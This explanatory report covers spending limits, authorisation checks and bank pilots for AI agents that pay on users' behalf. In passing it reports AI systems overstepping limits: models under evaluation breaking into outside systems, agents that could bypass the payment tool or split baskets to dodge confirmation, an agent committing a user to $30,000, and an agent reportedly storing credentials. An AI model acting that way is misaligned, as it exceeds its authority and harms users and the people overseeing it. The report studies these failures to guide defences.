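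The benchmark also tested whether AI models can judge these outcomes by reading the transcripts. Across all five levels, Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of the payments confirmed by the transfer record, while Mistral Medium 3.5 found 64.4% and missed 3,356. On a standard scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two models' agreement was 0.772 overall but only 0.167 at Level 3. Uchibeke had planned to compare the models with human reviewers on about 300 runs but did not finish doing so. A company that wants to know whether its agent paid the wrong recipient should therefore read the payment record first, though an AI reviewer may help to explain why a payment happened.

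### A check enforces only the limits it is given

The Open Agent Passport does not claim to stop every bad payment. Uchibeke's specification does not cover harmful side effects of actions that the policy permits, and it assumes that the agent's software calls the check before every payment. It also allows the check to refer a payment to a person instead of approving or refusing it. In March 2026, the reference software did not implement this option, so a pilot that depended on human approval would have had to build that step itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a rival design, adds that the passport identifies the agent but does not verify who sent each message. If a stranger gains access to the conversation and orders from the approved grocer, the order looks the same as one placed by the customer.

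Many of the agents' errors with money also fall within their budgets. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 175 of 960 payment runs failed. Duplicate payments were the main cause of 55 failures, and payments above the listed price were the main cause of another 55. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, a seller asked for another 0.1 cents for a document that both agents had already bought. Sonnet 5.5 paid and spent 1.3 cents in total. Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document from another seller for one cent and spent 2.2 cents in total. Both runs would pass a budget check, and the one with the duplicate payment might even look better because it cost less. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment, which ordinary software can do.

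Some of these rules are much easier to write than others. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested fraud detectors on simulated traffic based on real prices and payments. The detectors flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice, because each purchase carried an identifier that revealed the repeat. They flagged only 3% of sessions in which a genuine seller overcharged by 15% to 70%, a lower rate than the 6.5% of honest sessions they flagged by mistake. Honest prices also moved, and about one purchase in seven cost at least 15% more than the quote. Catching more of the overcharging would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate payments. A grocer with posted prices should be easier to monitor, since the software can require the charge to match the basket.

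The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. These included payments outside the agent's permitted area and payments diverted to another recipient, both of which an explicit allowlist is designed to refuse. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which built the detectors, and they had only about 30 sessions for each kind of fraud. Even so, their results are a good reason not to replace a fixed domain limit with software that looks for unusual payments.

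Agents that shop on ordinary websites have similar trouble with prices. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 continued to checkout despite abnormal prices, under both versions of its instructions. Newer models may do better, and a company can test this cheaply by changing a price between the product page and the checkout in a simulated shop.

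### Limits that are wrong before the check begins

A mandate creates a further risk, because the check enforces whatever limits the user signed. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed AP2 and found that manipulation at the consent stage could lead a user to approve looser limits than the user had asked for. They recommend several defences:

- The company keeps the agent's instructions, thresholds and tool permissions under version control and records every change.
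- A fixed rule outside the AI model decides when a proposed limit needs to go back to the user.
- The software treats a merchant's text as information about the purchase. A merchant can report a fee, but the report cannot justify a higher maximum or a missing restriction.
- Strict code converts the results from shopping tools into payment limits, and accepts only an expected format.
- The consent screen shows the exact maximum and says plainly if the mandate does not restrict the payee. It rejects a higher maximum or an unrestricted payee unless the user explicitly authorised the change, and signs only what it displayed.

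In the grocery pilot, the consent screen would show the grocer's name and the $50 maximum. The screen should reject a mandate for $75, or one that doesn't name the grocer, even if the agent gives a plausible reason. The company can test both cases before any customer joins.

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they ran their demonstrations on a system they built. The demonstrations show what can go wrong in an implementation, but not how often it would happen with real customers.

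A limit can also be missing because a developer never entered it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, examined the two sample shopping agents supplied with AP2 version 0.2. The sample for purchases with the user present created mandates with an empty list of constraints, and AP2's software found no violation in an empty list. Unless a developer who starts from this sample adds limits, the user still approves the basket, but the verifiers have no spending rule to enforce.

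Louck and colleagues propose a defence that compares the basket with the products and prices the user saw, and asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorise. The comparison detects a changed price or an added item, but it can't detect that an agent was steered towards a more expensive product if the basket matches a genuine listing. A clear budget helps in that case, and so does a confirmation screen if the user reads it.

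### When the test environment is not isolated

Companies should simulate all these failures in a test environment before a live pilot, but the test environment needs limits too. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into outside organisations' systems because the test environments were not properly isolated. A simple precaution for payment agents is to keep live cards, tokens and account logins out of the test environment, so that an agent that reaches a real shop cannot pay.

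## How much can still be lost inside the limits?

In the APort Vault benchmark, an authorisation check blocked every payment to a forbidden recipient, but a pilot can still lose money on payments that its rules allow. The loss depends on how many agents go wrong at once, how much each can spend and how quickly someone stops them. A one-day fault in the grocery pilot could cost $10,000, $50,000 or $2.5 million, depending on which limits the company set and where it enforced them.

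### The exposure formula

Exposure is the most money a pilot can lose before someone stops the agents, ignoring refunds. It is the smaller of two amounts:

- the number of affected agents × the most each agent can spend before someone stops it
- any limit on what the whole pilot can spend in that time

Suppose a faulty update makes all 500 grocery agents place large, unwanted orders, and the company stops them after one day. Each agent can make two payments of $50, so the exposure is 500 × 2 × $50 = $50,000. If the company also caps the whole pilot at $10,000 a day, the exposure falls to $10,000.

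| What goes wrong | Affected agents | Most each can spend | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A misleading product page fools one household's agent for a day | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| A shared fault lasts one day | 500 | $100 | $50,000 |
| The same fault, with a pilot-wide cap of $10,000 a day | 500 | $100 | $10,000 |
| A shared fault lasts two days or more within one month | 500 | $150, the monthly cap | $75,000 |
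| A shared fault lasts one day, and the agents hold cards with $5,000 limits | 500 | $5,000 | $2.5 million |

Agents that run on the same model, instructions and payment tool are likely to fail together, so a company should normally count all of them as affected.

In the last row, the agents can use the cards without going through the payment tool that enforces the $50 limit, for example by typing the card number into another checkout. Only the card's own limit then caps the exposure, because the company's lower limits have no effect. Even Stripe's default limit of $500 a day on a new card would let the 500 agents spend $250,000 in a day. The calculation should therefore use only limits that would still hold if the agent ignored its instructions and bypassed the tool.

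A pilot-wide cap can block valid orders even when nothing is wrong. The 500 households can spend at most $75,000 a month, or about $2,500 a day on average, which is well below the cap of $10,000 a day. But if they all placed a $37.50 order on the same Saturday, the orders would total $18,750, and nearly half would fail. A faulty group of agents could also use up the cap early in the day and block everyone else's orders.

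The possible loss depends as much on how long a fault lasts as on the size of the cap. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, uses a policy engine to decline any request that would take the day's accepted spending above a budget. A rule like this limits the loss for one day, so a fault that lasts three days can cost three times the daily budget.

The company also needs to know when its provider's day begins. Stripe's daily and monthly limits restart at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York. Suppose each card has a $100 daily limit and a fault begins a few minutes before midnight UTC on the last day of the month. Each agent could spend $100 before the limits restart and another $100 just after. The pilot could lose $100,000 within minutes, twice as much as it could lose in a one-day fault.

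### Payments that pass one at a time

A check that looks at each payment separately can approve a series of payments that the user would never have approved together. Ten $38 orders total $380, but each passes a $50 limit. If payments above $50 need the user's confirmation, an agent can also avoid that step by splitting a $90 basket into two $45 payments. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, just because a smaller basket went through after a larger one failed.

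Duplicate orders often happen because a confirmation is lost. The grocer charges the card, but the agent never receives the confirmation and orders again. Both payments go to the right vendor for an ordinary amount. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes the same problem with AP2's signed mandates, which a badly configured agent can resubmit several times while they remain valid. The usual remedy is to give each order an identifier and reuse it for every retry, so the provider can recognise repeat requests.

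This remedy does not work if the agent changes shops. Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) describes a test in which Meta's shopping agent, Muse, tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, failed, and then completed a purchase from Sephora. Reuters did not report a duplicate charge. But if one of the Ulta orders had gone through and only the confirmation had failed, the user would have paid both shops, and neither shop could have spotted the repeat. Before an agent tries a second vendor, its software should confirm that no order went through at the first.

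Cumulative limits catch repeated payments and large payments split into smaller ones. Cross River's *Velocity controls* describes card controls that add up the amounts and count the payments over a set period. These controls need an accurate running total. Suppose the grocery pilot has spent $9,960 of its $10,000 daily cap when 200 agents each submit a $38 order at once. If the software reads the total, approves the order and updates the total in separate steps, it can check all 200 orders against $9,960 and approve them, bringing the day's spending to $17,560. To prevent this, the software has to check and update the total in a single indivisible (atomic) step, so that it checks each order against a total that includes every order already approved.

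Khan (2026) tested this failure in *Token Budgets*, using budgets for AI computing costs. Several agents sharing a budget overspent in all 30 runs when the counter had no lock, and in none when it was properly locked. A simple counter was enough when only one agent was running, so a company that tests its agents one at a time could miss the fault.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats both problems as matters of protocol security. The 18 properties it checks include that one identifier causes at most one payment and that a budget holds even when several payments run at once. The researchers used proof software to examine four protocols, including AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and report 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies across those properties. Most of this evidence comes from models of the written specifications, so it shows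 what the rules permit and not how often live systems fail.

A stricter method is to reserve the money first. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), trusted software records an identifier, a payee and a limit in a ledger before it asks the payment provider for a payment instruction, such as a single-use virtual card. For payment *j*, let *r* be the amount reserved, *u* the limit on the instruction and *a* the amount charged. If the budget is *B*, the method needs three conditions:

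- The reservations add up to no more than the budget: Σ *r*ⱼ ≤ *B*.
- No instruction has a limit above its reservation: *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ.
- No merchant can charge more than the instruction's limit, including fees and retries: *a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ.

Total charges therefore cannot exceed the budget: Σ *a*ⱼ ≤ *B*. The third condition depends on the provider, and a card that accepts a late tip above its limit would violate it. The method also uses up budget on orders that never go through, because the software never removes or lowers an entry in the ledger. Three abandoned $45 orders would leave a household with $15 of its $150 monthly budget.

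### Limiting the number of changes

Even an accurate cap on total spending can allow combinations of payments that the user did not authorise. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a finance agent that has to make one payout of 12 units and three of 4 units each. The payer will be away when the money goes out, so they approve the original recipient and an alternative for each payout in advance. At most one payout may switch to its alternative.

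The business later decides to send the 12-unit payout to its alternative recipient and leave the other three unchanged. The payouts fall due before the payment system can verify this decision. An attacker who controls the agent has valid permission for all eight possible payments and can mix them.

The payer could limit the changes by amount or by number. An amount cap restricts the total that the alternative recipients can receive. It must be at least 12 units, or the system would block an approved change to the largest payout. But a 12-unit cap would also allow changes to all three 4-unit payouts. A limit on the number of changes allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, whatever its size.

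| Payout | Correct recipient | Worst attack under a 12-unit cap | Worst attack under a limit of one change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 units | Alternative | Original (wrong) | Original (wrong) |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Alternative (wrong) |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| Paid to the wrong recipients | 0 | 24 units | 16 units |

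No rule can reduce the loss below 16 units without blocking a plan the payer approved. In the last column, the agent changes only the recipient of the second payout. This is one of the approved plans, and it would be the correct one in other circumstances. The system cannot determine which plan is correct this time, so it has to allow the same four payments now, and 12 + 4 = 16 units go to the wrong recipients.

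The result depends on several assumptions:

- The payments fall due before the system can verify the chosen plan or cancel the old permissions. If a trusted check arrives in time for every payment, the wrong amount falls to zero.
- The payer has approved every plan with up to the permitted number of changes.
- One trusted system checks each payment and updates the counter atomically. Every route to the money uses the same counter, and a reissued credential does not reset it.
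- The attacker can choose and reorder approved payments but cannot forge signatures or alter the accounts.

Some payments may be able to wait for confirmation. If the 12-unit payout could wait and only the three 4-unit payouts had to go out early, the worst-case loss would fall from 16 units to 8.

The advantage over an amount cap was usually smaller than the one-third reduction in this example. Zheng and colleagues calculated the worst case for batches of 16 to 64 payments in which a quarter of the recipients could change. Limiting the number of changes reduced the total wrong amount by about 16% to 17% with simulated bank transactions, and by 10% to 13% with amounts from a set of test scenarios. When they kept the original payment sequences from those scenarios, the reduction was only 2.7%. The two limits work equally well if all payments are the same size, or if at least half the recipients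 can change. An ordinary count limit works as well as ActWithin if the company sets it up correctly.

In the grocery pilot, the company would face the same choice if it added a backup grocer for when the first was out of stock. A $50 monthly cap at the backup would allow five unexpected $10 orders, while a one-order limit would allow only one. The company could use both limits.

### Permitted but wrong payments

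A payment can also go to the correct vendor, within every limit, and still buy something the user does not want. In November 2026, Visa released a benchmark of how well AI models choose products. It gave 22 models three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a TV for a customer who initially mentions only some requirements. The models failed 42.8% of attempts, and 54% of those failures still ended in a purchase, or about 23% of all attempts.

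Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, because Visa also marked a model as failing if it bought before discovering all the customer's requirements. The tests simulated the shopping and did not yet cover checkout or payment. An agent probably has fewer requirements to discover for a repeat grocery order than for a new TV, so a grocery agent may do better.

A simpler error is buying the wrong quantity. In Ecommpay's *Agent loops, chargeback blind spots, and the 1,000 eggs problem*, a payments executive imagines an agent that takes an order for 1,000 eggs literally. A $50 limit would reduce the damage, but at 30 cents an egg the agent could still buy 166. A quantity limit for each product would catch the error much earlier.

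Tests with real money have produced less dramatic errors that a customer could easily overlook. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a test in which the advertising agency Dentsu gave Muse and OpenAI's Dot access to a credit card. Dentsu set a price cap for each category, such as $80 for toys. Muse waited until Black Friday to buy and spent $14.32 more than it would have midweek. Muse also considered only one brand in eight of the ten cases where Dentsu did not specify one.

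In the Reuters test, Muse set itself a $60 limit for athletic shoes and suggested only Skechers, although Nike and Adidas sell many shoes below that price. Only some of the gifts arrived by the deadline, and a late gift can be useless even if it costs exactly what the user agreed to pay.

A vendor limit is much looser if the vendor is a marketplace. The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission* describes Buy for Me, a feature that lets customers buy from outside shops without leaving Amazon. One stationery seller received orders for discontinued or sold-out products. Amazon also illustrated one of her vinyl stickers with a photo of trousers. An agent allowed to use Amazon's website could therefore reach many independent shops through unreliable listings. A pilot meant to test one seller has to check each item's seller as well as the website.

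The listings from another shop included gift cards. If the agent buys a $50 gift card from an approved shop, the payment passes the vendor and amount checks, but anyone who obtains the code can then spend the money on other goods, outside the agent's limits. A category limit does not reliably prevent this, because a supermarket that sells gift cards, phones and alcohol still has a supermarket's category code. The payment tool can exclude these products if it can read the basket.

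Small payments for unwanted renewals can add up to a large loss. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, Downes gives the example of a retailer's agent that automatically repeats orders of milk or toiletries. Downes describes this as a future possibility for UK shoppers, because UK payment rules require active consent at the point of sale.

Suppose a fault in the grocery pilot signs all 500 households up for a $12 monthly delivery plan they do not want. The charges come to $6,000 a month and stay within every limit. If nobody notices for a year, the households lose $72,000, more than the $50,000 they could lose in a one-day fault. To stop the renewals automatically, the company would have to put an expiry date on the payment credential as well as on the agent's authority.

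### Gross loss and loss after refunds

Exposure is a gross figure, before any refunds. Suppose the one-day fault produces 1,000 unwanted orders of $50 each. The grocer cancels and refunds 600 before delivery but will not take back the other 400 because they contain fresh food. The gross loss is $50,000, and the net loss is $20,000 plus any cancellation fees. A company should report both figures, because the gross loss shows how well the limits contained the fault, while the net loss also depends on the grocer's return policy and how quickly customers complain.

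A shop may accept normal returns even if it treats the agent's purchase as the customer's own. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target treats purchases through its Gemini-powered shopping assistant this way but still accepts returns under its standard policy. Getting the money back through a bank may be harder. In KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, several large banks warn that a charge may stand if the customer authorised the agent and the agent misunderstood.

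Some issuers offer more protection. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that American Express has said it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by specified AI agents' errors. This reduces the customer's loss, but someone else still has to bear it.

Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which found that slow record-keeping led to a duplicate payment of $544. The recipient cashed the original cheque before the university could stop it, and the university never recovered the money. The audit did not involve an AI agent, but an agent could cause the same loss by issuing a replacement payment before cancelling the first.

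Even a full refund can arrive too late to prevent inconvenience. If a household's agent spends its $150 allowance on unwanted goods, the household cannot use the agent to buy food until the company restores the allowance, which may happen long before or after the refund arrives.

### Harms that no spending cap limits

An agent can leak information without spending any money. A technology founder told CBS News that an agent might mistake a phishing site for a legitimate shop and enter the user's card number. A scoped credential limits the financial damage, but a spending cap cannot undo the leak of a home address or shopping history. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* warns that a signed mandate may contain details of the purchase and the user's budget, which can leak if developers copy mandates into logs.

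Storing a customer's login details creates a similar risk. Amazon told Reuters that Muse appeared to capture and store customer credentials and to collect account data. Meta declined to comment on these specific claims.

An agent can also commit a user to a payment it has no power to make. CBS News reported that Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, asked an agent to find him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a place for $30,000, which he could not afford. A $50 card limit would not stop an agent from accepting an offer by email. If an agent can send messages or accept terms, it needs a separate rule on what it may agree to.

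The company that runs the agent may face large computing bills even if the agent buys nothing. One executive quoted by Ecommpay imagines two agents negotiating over a handbag until they have used $300 of computing time without completing the sale. Khan documents 63 real cases in which agent software exceeded its computing budget. A company needs a separate limit for these costs because the payment provider does not see them.

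Finally, an agent may fail to make a payment that the user needs. In PYMNTS's *Visa Says Payment Choice Keeps High-Value Shoppers at Checkout*, a Visa executive estimates that agents encounter a failure during a purchase about 70% of the time on websites designed for people. Visa sells services meant to prevent such failures, so the figure needs independent confirmation, but the tests with real money had similar problems. In the Dentsu test, the bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand before the test could continue.

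Tighter spending limits can make missed payments more likely. If a cap blocks a $40 insurance premium, the household could lose its cover and face a bill of thousands of dollars, while the agent's spending record would show only that it had spent $40 less.

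## What have banks and card networks tested with real payments?

Banks and card networks have shown in several countries that a payment started by an AI agent can pass through their existing systems. But the companies running the main pilots have not published how often these payments fail or end in a dispute, or how often the agent buys the wrong thing. Most announcements describe one or two purchases. Two pilots, one with shoppers in India and one with business invoices, process payments for a continuing group of users, but the companies have not disclosed how many payments the agents have made.

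One completed payment proves that the agent, merchant, card network and issuer can work together, but a bank that announces one may have needed one attempt or twenty. Measuring how often payments go wrong is much harder, because a company has to count every attempt, including payments the issuer declined and purchases customers returned.

### Demonstrations with a few purchases

In March 2026, Santander and Mastercard had an AI agent buy a T-shirt in Spain. Santander (2026) called this Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The bank ran the test in a controlled environment but processed the payment through its live systems. The test used Agent Pay, Mastercard's framework for identifying agents to the other parties in a payment. The Paypers, a payments news site, described the test as a pilot, not a commercial rollout. The agent had predefined limits, but the purchase fell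 within them, so it did not test whether they would block a forbidden payment. Santander has not reported having the agent attempt one.

Mastercard had already completed similar payments in Australia and New Zealand. In Australia in January, according to Mastercard, an agent bought cinema tickets with a Commonwealth Bank debit card, and accommodation in the ski resort of Thredbo was booked with a Westpac credit card. In New Zealand in February, cinema tickets were bought with a Westpac debit card (Westpac, 2026), and a second payment was made for a hotel in Queenstown. According to The Paypers, both New Zealand purchases used Matilda, a language model from the company Maincode.

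In these tests, the issuer, the merchant and the merchant's bank could all see that an agent was paying. An issuer that recognises agent payments can apply separate rules to them, but recognising them doesn't help it tell whether the agent chose the right film. Mastercard says the New Zealand cardholder consented to the ticket purchase, so the test did not involve spending without the user's knowledge.

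In Germany, the payment processor Worldline (2026) completed a payment with ING and Visa that had a clearer approval step. The consumer told a merchant's AI agent what to buy and when. According to The Paypers, the agent found a suitable product and the consumer confirmed the purchase with a passkey. The confirmation satisfied Strong Customer Authentication, the European requirement that customers prove their identity in two independent ways for most online payments.

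According to Macovei (2026), in *Europe's live agentic payment*, the three companies present the payment mainly as evidence that agents can work with issuer control, consumer consent and European rules, and less as a technical demonstration. One payment is enough to show that this is possible, but the test provides no evidence about unattended payments because the consumer approved the specific purchase. The consumer had also already chosen where to shop, since the agent belonged to the merchant.

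Many other announcements follow this pattern. CaixaBank (2026) reported its first agent payment on the same day as the German one, using real card data and existing merchant systems. Mastercard (2026) announced South Korea's first, a ride booked through the travel company hoppa. Claims to be first depend on small differences in wording. Three months after the Santander test, Mastercard (2026), ING and Worldline announced "Europe's first end-to-end agentic payment transaction in production with Mastercard", which took place in the Netherlands. The number of these announcements shows how widely the systems can connect, but little about how reliable the agents are.

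In early 2026, DBS, a bank in Singapore, used AI agents to buy food and drink with DBS credit and debit cards. The announcement, AAP's *DBS is First Bank in Asia Pacific to Pilot Visa Intelligent Commerce*, does not give the number of purchases. DBS and Visa said they would explore online shopping and travel bookings next. The food and drink purchases are weak evidence for how agents will handle those, because they did not involve complications such as fare conditions or non-refundable hotel bookings.

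Visa has since brought more banks into such tests. In Singapore, it started its Agentic Ready programme with 13 banks and financial technology companies. PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments* reports that banks in the first phase run agent payments with selected merchants in "production-grade testing environments", so that they can learn how the payments behave and develop their own policies. This is closer to a measuring trial than a single purchase is, although it is unclear from the quoted phrase whether every test moves real money. PYMNTS's *Visa and BBVA Show AI Agents Can Pay on Card Rails* describes one public result, another single payment, this time by the Spanish bank BBVA. It also relied on a passkey.

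The largest number of payments in these announcements comes from Visa's early pilots with technology companies such as Skyfire and Ramp. FinTech Global's *Visa pilots prove secure AI-driven payments are ready for mainstream use* reports "hundreds" of controlled payments in live environments. That number is not enough to show what the headline claims. The pilots included product purchases through an automated browser, fashion checkouts and business bills, which can go wrong in different ways. Nobody can calculate an error rate for any of these payment types without knowing how many attempts of that type failed.

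### India's pilot with groceries and food delivery

The Indian pilot is closest to the grocery example. Razorpay, a payments company, launched it in October 2025 with OpenAI and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates UPI. It started as a private beta, according to PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*. Razorpay named the online grocer BigBasket among the first merchants, with Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank as banking partners. Customers could order from BigBasket inside ChatGPT. Fintech News Singapore describes a second use, in which customers topped up a mobile plan through an AI assistant in Vodafone Idea's app.

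Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments* reports that the companies running the pilot wanted to learn how to extend the service to other kinds of purchase and how agents could complete UPI payments autonomously.

In early 2026, Razorpay and NPCI extended the pilot to Anthropic's Claude. The Paypers' *Razorpay and NPCI launch agentic payments on Claude* lists the food delivery services Zomato and Swiggy and the grocery delivery service Zepto as vendors. A limited group of users could take part, and the companies gave no date for a wider launch. The payments use Reserve Pay, so the user does not enter a PIN for every order.

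Claude still presents options and waits for the user to confirm before it completes a purchase. This confirmation is weaker than a PIN because the user gives it in the chat, not to the bank. If the software mistook a question about a pizza for an order, the bank would receive a valid claim on money the user had already reserved. The reserve would only limit the loss.

Published figures for the payment limit differ. Business Today's *NPCI & Anthropic Test AI-Driven Shopping* gives a maximum of 15,000 rupees, or roughly $160, for automated payments in the pilot. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, reports that banks limited Reserve Pay blocks to $105.44 for up to 90 days. A block that small could not cover a 15,000-rupee payment, so the pilot may have had a different limit, or the limit may have changed between the two reports.

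If the lower figure applies to each block, a user who reserves the maximum at Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto puts 3 × $105.44 = $316.32 at risk. The user could reduce this by reserving less or by revoking consent, which the pilot allows at any time.

The companies have not published the number of users or payments, or any figures for errors, refunds or disputes. Rahul Kothari, Razorpay's chief operating officer, offers the most specific lesson in Hindustan Times' *India must lead agentic payment regulation*, where he says users fear losing control but are not really afraid of AI payments. He names real-time tracking, instant revocation and spending limits as the features to get right. Razorpay sells the service, and Kothari gives no data on how many users felt this way.

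Hindustan Times also discusses who should pay when an agent makes a mistake, which existing rules may not settle. In one of the newspaper's examples, an agent books a flight and the airline charges twice. The user, the AI platform, the payment processor and the airline could each argue that someone else is liable. A pilot could at least record how often such cases occur and who ends up paying.

In September 2026, India's NPCI was preparing a national protocol that would let agents make small UPI payments without approval for each one, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). Apetrei says low-value, frequent purchases such as groceries were likely to come first. NPCI planned to launch the protocol at a conference in Mumbai but told the industry the evening before that it would postpone the launch.

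*UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (Business Standard, 2026) cites five people with knowledge of the decision, who said NPCI was awaiting clearance from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The remaining work concerned user protection, liability when agents go wrong, and governance. Nearly a year of pilots with named vendors had not settled these issues for unattended payments across a national system, though the report does not link the delay to a fault in the pilots. NPCI did not answer the newspaper's questions.

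### How the invoice pilot works

In October 2026, Visa began a live pilot with BILL, which makes software that businesses use to pay their bills, and Billtrust, which makes software that suppliers use to collect payments. After a company approves an invoice, an employee often has to log in to the supplier's website and type in the card details. In the pilot, an AI agent does this instead.

Suppose a café chain owes a supplier $1,840 for coffee cups. The amounts are invented, but Visa describes the process:

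1. The café approves the invoice for payment. The agent does not decide whether the café needs cups or whether $1,840 is a fair price.
2. BILL's agent, which BILL has registered in Visa's directory of agents, receives a tokenised card credential. Payment controls tie the credential to the café's approved instruction.
3. The agent starts the payment on the supplier's Billtrust portal. Billtrust checks the agent's identity through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and lets it in, so the agent does not need the café's password or have to pass a test designed to block bots.
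4. The agent pays by card through a payment path tied to that invoice.
5. The companies can see when the issuer authorises the payment and when it completes, and the supplier receives the information needed to match the payment to the invoice.

Smith notes in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* that nobody has to authenticate the payment at step 4. The purchase still has human approval, because a person at the café approved the invoice at step 1, and the agent only pays that debt.

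The agent has few decisions to make under this design, but it can still make errors. It might pay the $1,840 twice, or apply the payment to another open invoice from the same supplier. The approved amount can also become wrong if, for example, the supplier grants a $200 credit for broken cups after the café approves the invoice, so that the café owes only $1,640. The companies have not said how the agent handles changes made after approval, or whether the card credential stops working after one payment. Both are worth testing for anyone who joins the pilot.

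A fraudulent invoice is harder to deal with. If an employee approves a bill for cups that never arrived, the agent will pay it as authorised. The café would lose the money even though the payment controls worked as designed, so it has to check deliveries and supplier details before anyone approves a bill.

According to The Paypers, the pilot was already processing payments between participating buyers and suppliers when the companies announced it. It is therefore an operating service for a restricted group, not just a one-off demonstration. But the companies have not said how many payments it has processed or how many failed. Fraza's *Visa тестує оплату рахунків за допомогою ШІ-агентів*, a Ukrainian news report, also criticizes the lack of performance and safety figures.

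### Paying an invoice and choosing a purchase

An agent made more of the decisions in a payment by Lianlian, a Chinese payments company. In July 2026, Visa and Lianlian announced that an agent called LoopXPay had obtained and paid for a product sample from a supplier (Visa, 2026). According to Grant (2026), the agent worked out what the business needed, suggested and compared suppliers, and placed the order. It had to stay within set spending and approval limits.

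| Decision or check | Invoice agent | LoopXPay agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to buy | The buyer has already decided | The agent identifies the need |
| Which supplier | The approved invoice names it | The agent suggests and compares suppliers |
| How much to pay | The approved invoice states it | Depends on the choice of supplier, within spending limits |
| How to spot an error | Compare the payment with the invoice | Judge whether the product and supplier suited the business |

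The last row matters most for a pilot because BILL and Billtrust could automatically compare every payment with the approved invoice, and so measure and publish an error rate at little cost. If the invoice is for $1,840 and the agent pays $1,480, the payment is wrong, and nobody needs to ask the café what it wanted.

Choosing a supplier has no such simple test. LoopXPay might buy a sample that is cheap and arrives on time but is the wrong material, and the payment record would show no problem. A single completed order isn't enough to measure these errors. Lianlian would have to ask buyers about many purchases, ideally without telling them whether an agent or an employee had chosen the product.

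Good results with invoices would show that an agent can carry out a decision accurately, which is valuable because businesses have many recurring, predictable bills. They would not justify letting the same agent choose suppliers. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) similarly describes the current pilots as far from agents that select vendors and negotiate terms on their own.

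### The Kinexys test did not move real money

Daly groups the live invoice pilot with a test by Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company. But Singh reports in *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* that the Kinexys transactions were simulated. The companies ran a proof of concept in a test environment, though some reports call it a live pilot.

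iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* describes a simulation involving a company with subsidiaries in Frankfurt and London. If the Frankfurt account fell below €4.5 million, Hyundai Card's agent had to top it up with pounds from London. The agent could buy up to €800,000 and compared three quotes, one from Kinexys's agent and two from simulated banks. Kinexys then checked the identity and signed mandate of Hyundai Card's agent before executing the trade, referring it to a person or refusing it.

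In one case, the system blocked a trade that would have left the London account below its minimum. This is the only refusal of a specific transaction in the pilots discussed here. The check is useful because a trade could have the right recipient and a permitted amount and still leave London short of money. But one refusal in a planned demonstration does not show how often the check would work, or how often it would block a trade that the company needed.

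Under these limits, a single purchase may also not be enough to restore the minimum balance, a problem that a longer trial could examine. If the Frankfurt balance fell to €3.5 million, a purchase of €800,000 would raise it to only €4.3 million, €200,000 short of the minimum. The company would need to decide in advance whether the agent may make a second purchase or must ask a person.

In CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*, Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys says of the agent's limits, "The agent will never be able to do anything out of the box." That would be true only if every route to the money passed through the same checks. Kinexys developed the agents for both sides, according to iProUP, so the test did not show how its system would handle another company's agent. The next phase, planned for the first half of 2027, will involve several agents negotiating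 with each other. Singh reports that Toh told CNBC the technology was not the biggest hurdle and pointed to accountability and the lack of direct human oversight.

### What the companies disclosed

The table separates demonstrations, which show that a payment can go through, from live pilots with continuing use, which could be used to measure errors. "Not disclosed" means the companies gave no figure in their public accounts of the pilot.

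| Pilot and date | Permitted domain | Who approved the payment | Payments disclosed | Results published | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPCI, Razorpay and OpenAI, October 2025 | BigBasket groceries; Vodafone Idea top-ups | User, through preset spending limits | Not disclosed | No error or dispute figures | Continuing pilot |
| Extension to Claude, early 2026 | Named food and grocery services | User sets a limit per merchant and confirms the order | Not disclosed | No error or dispute figures | Continuing pilot |
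| Mastercard in Australia, January 2026 | Cinema tickets; accommodation | Cardholder | 2 | Both completed | Demonstration |
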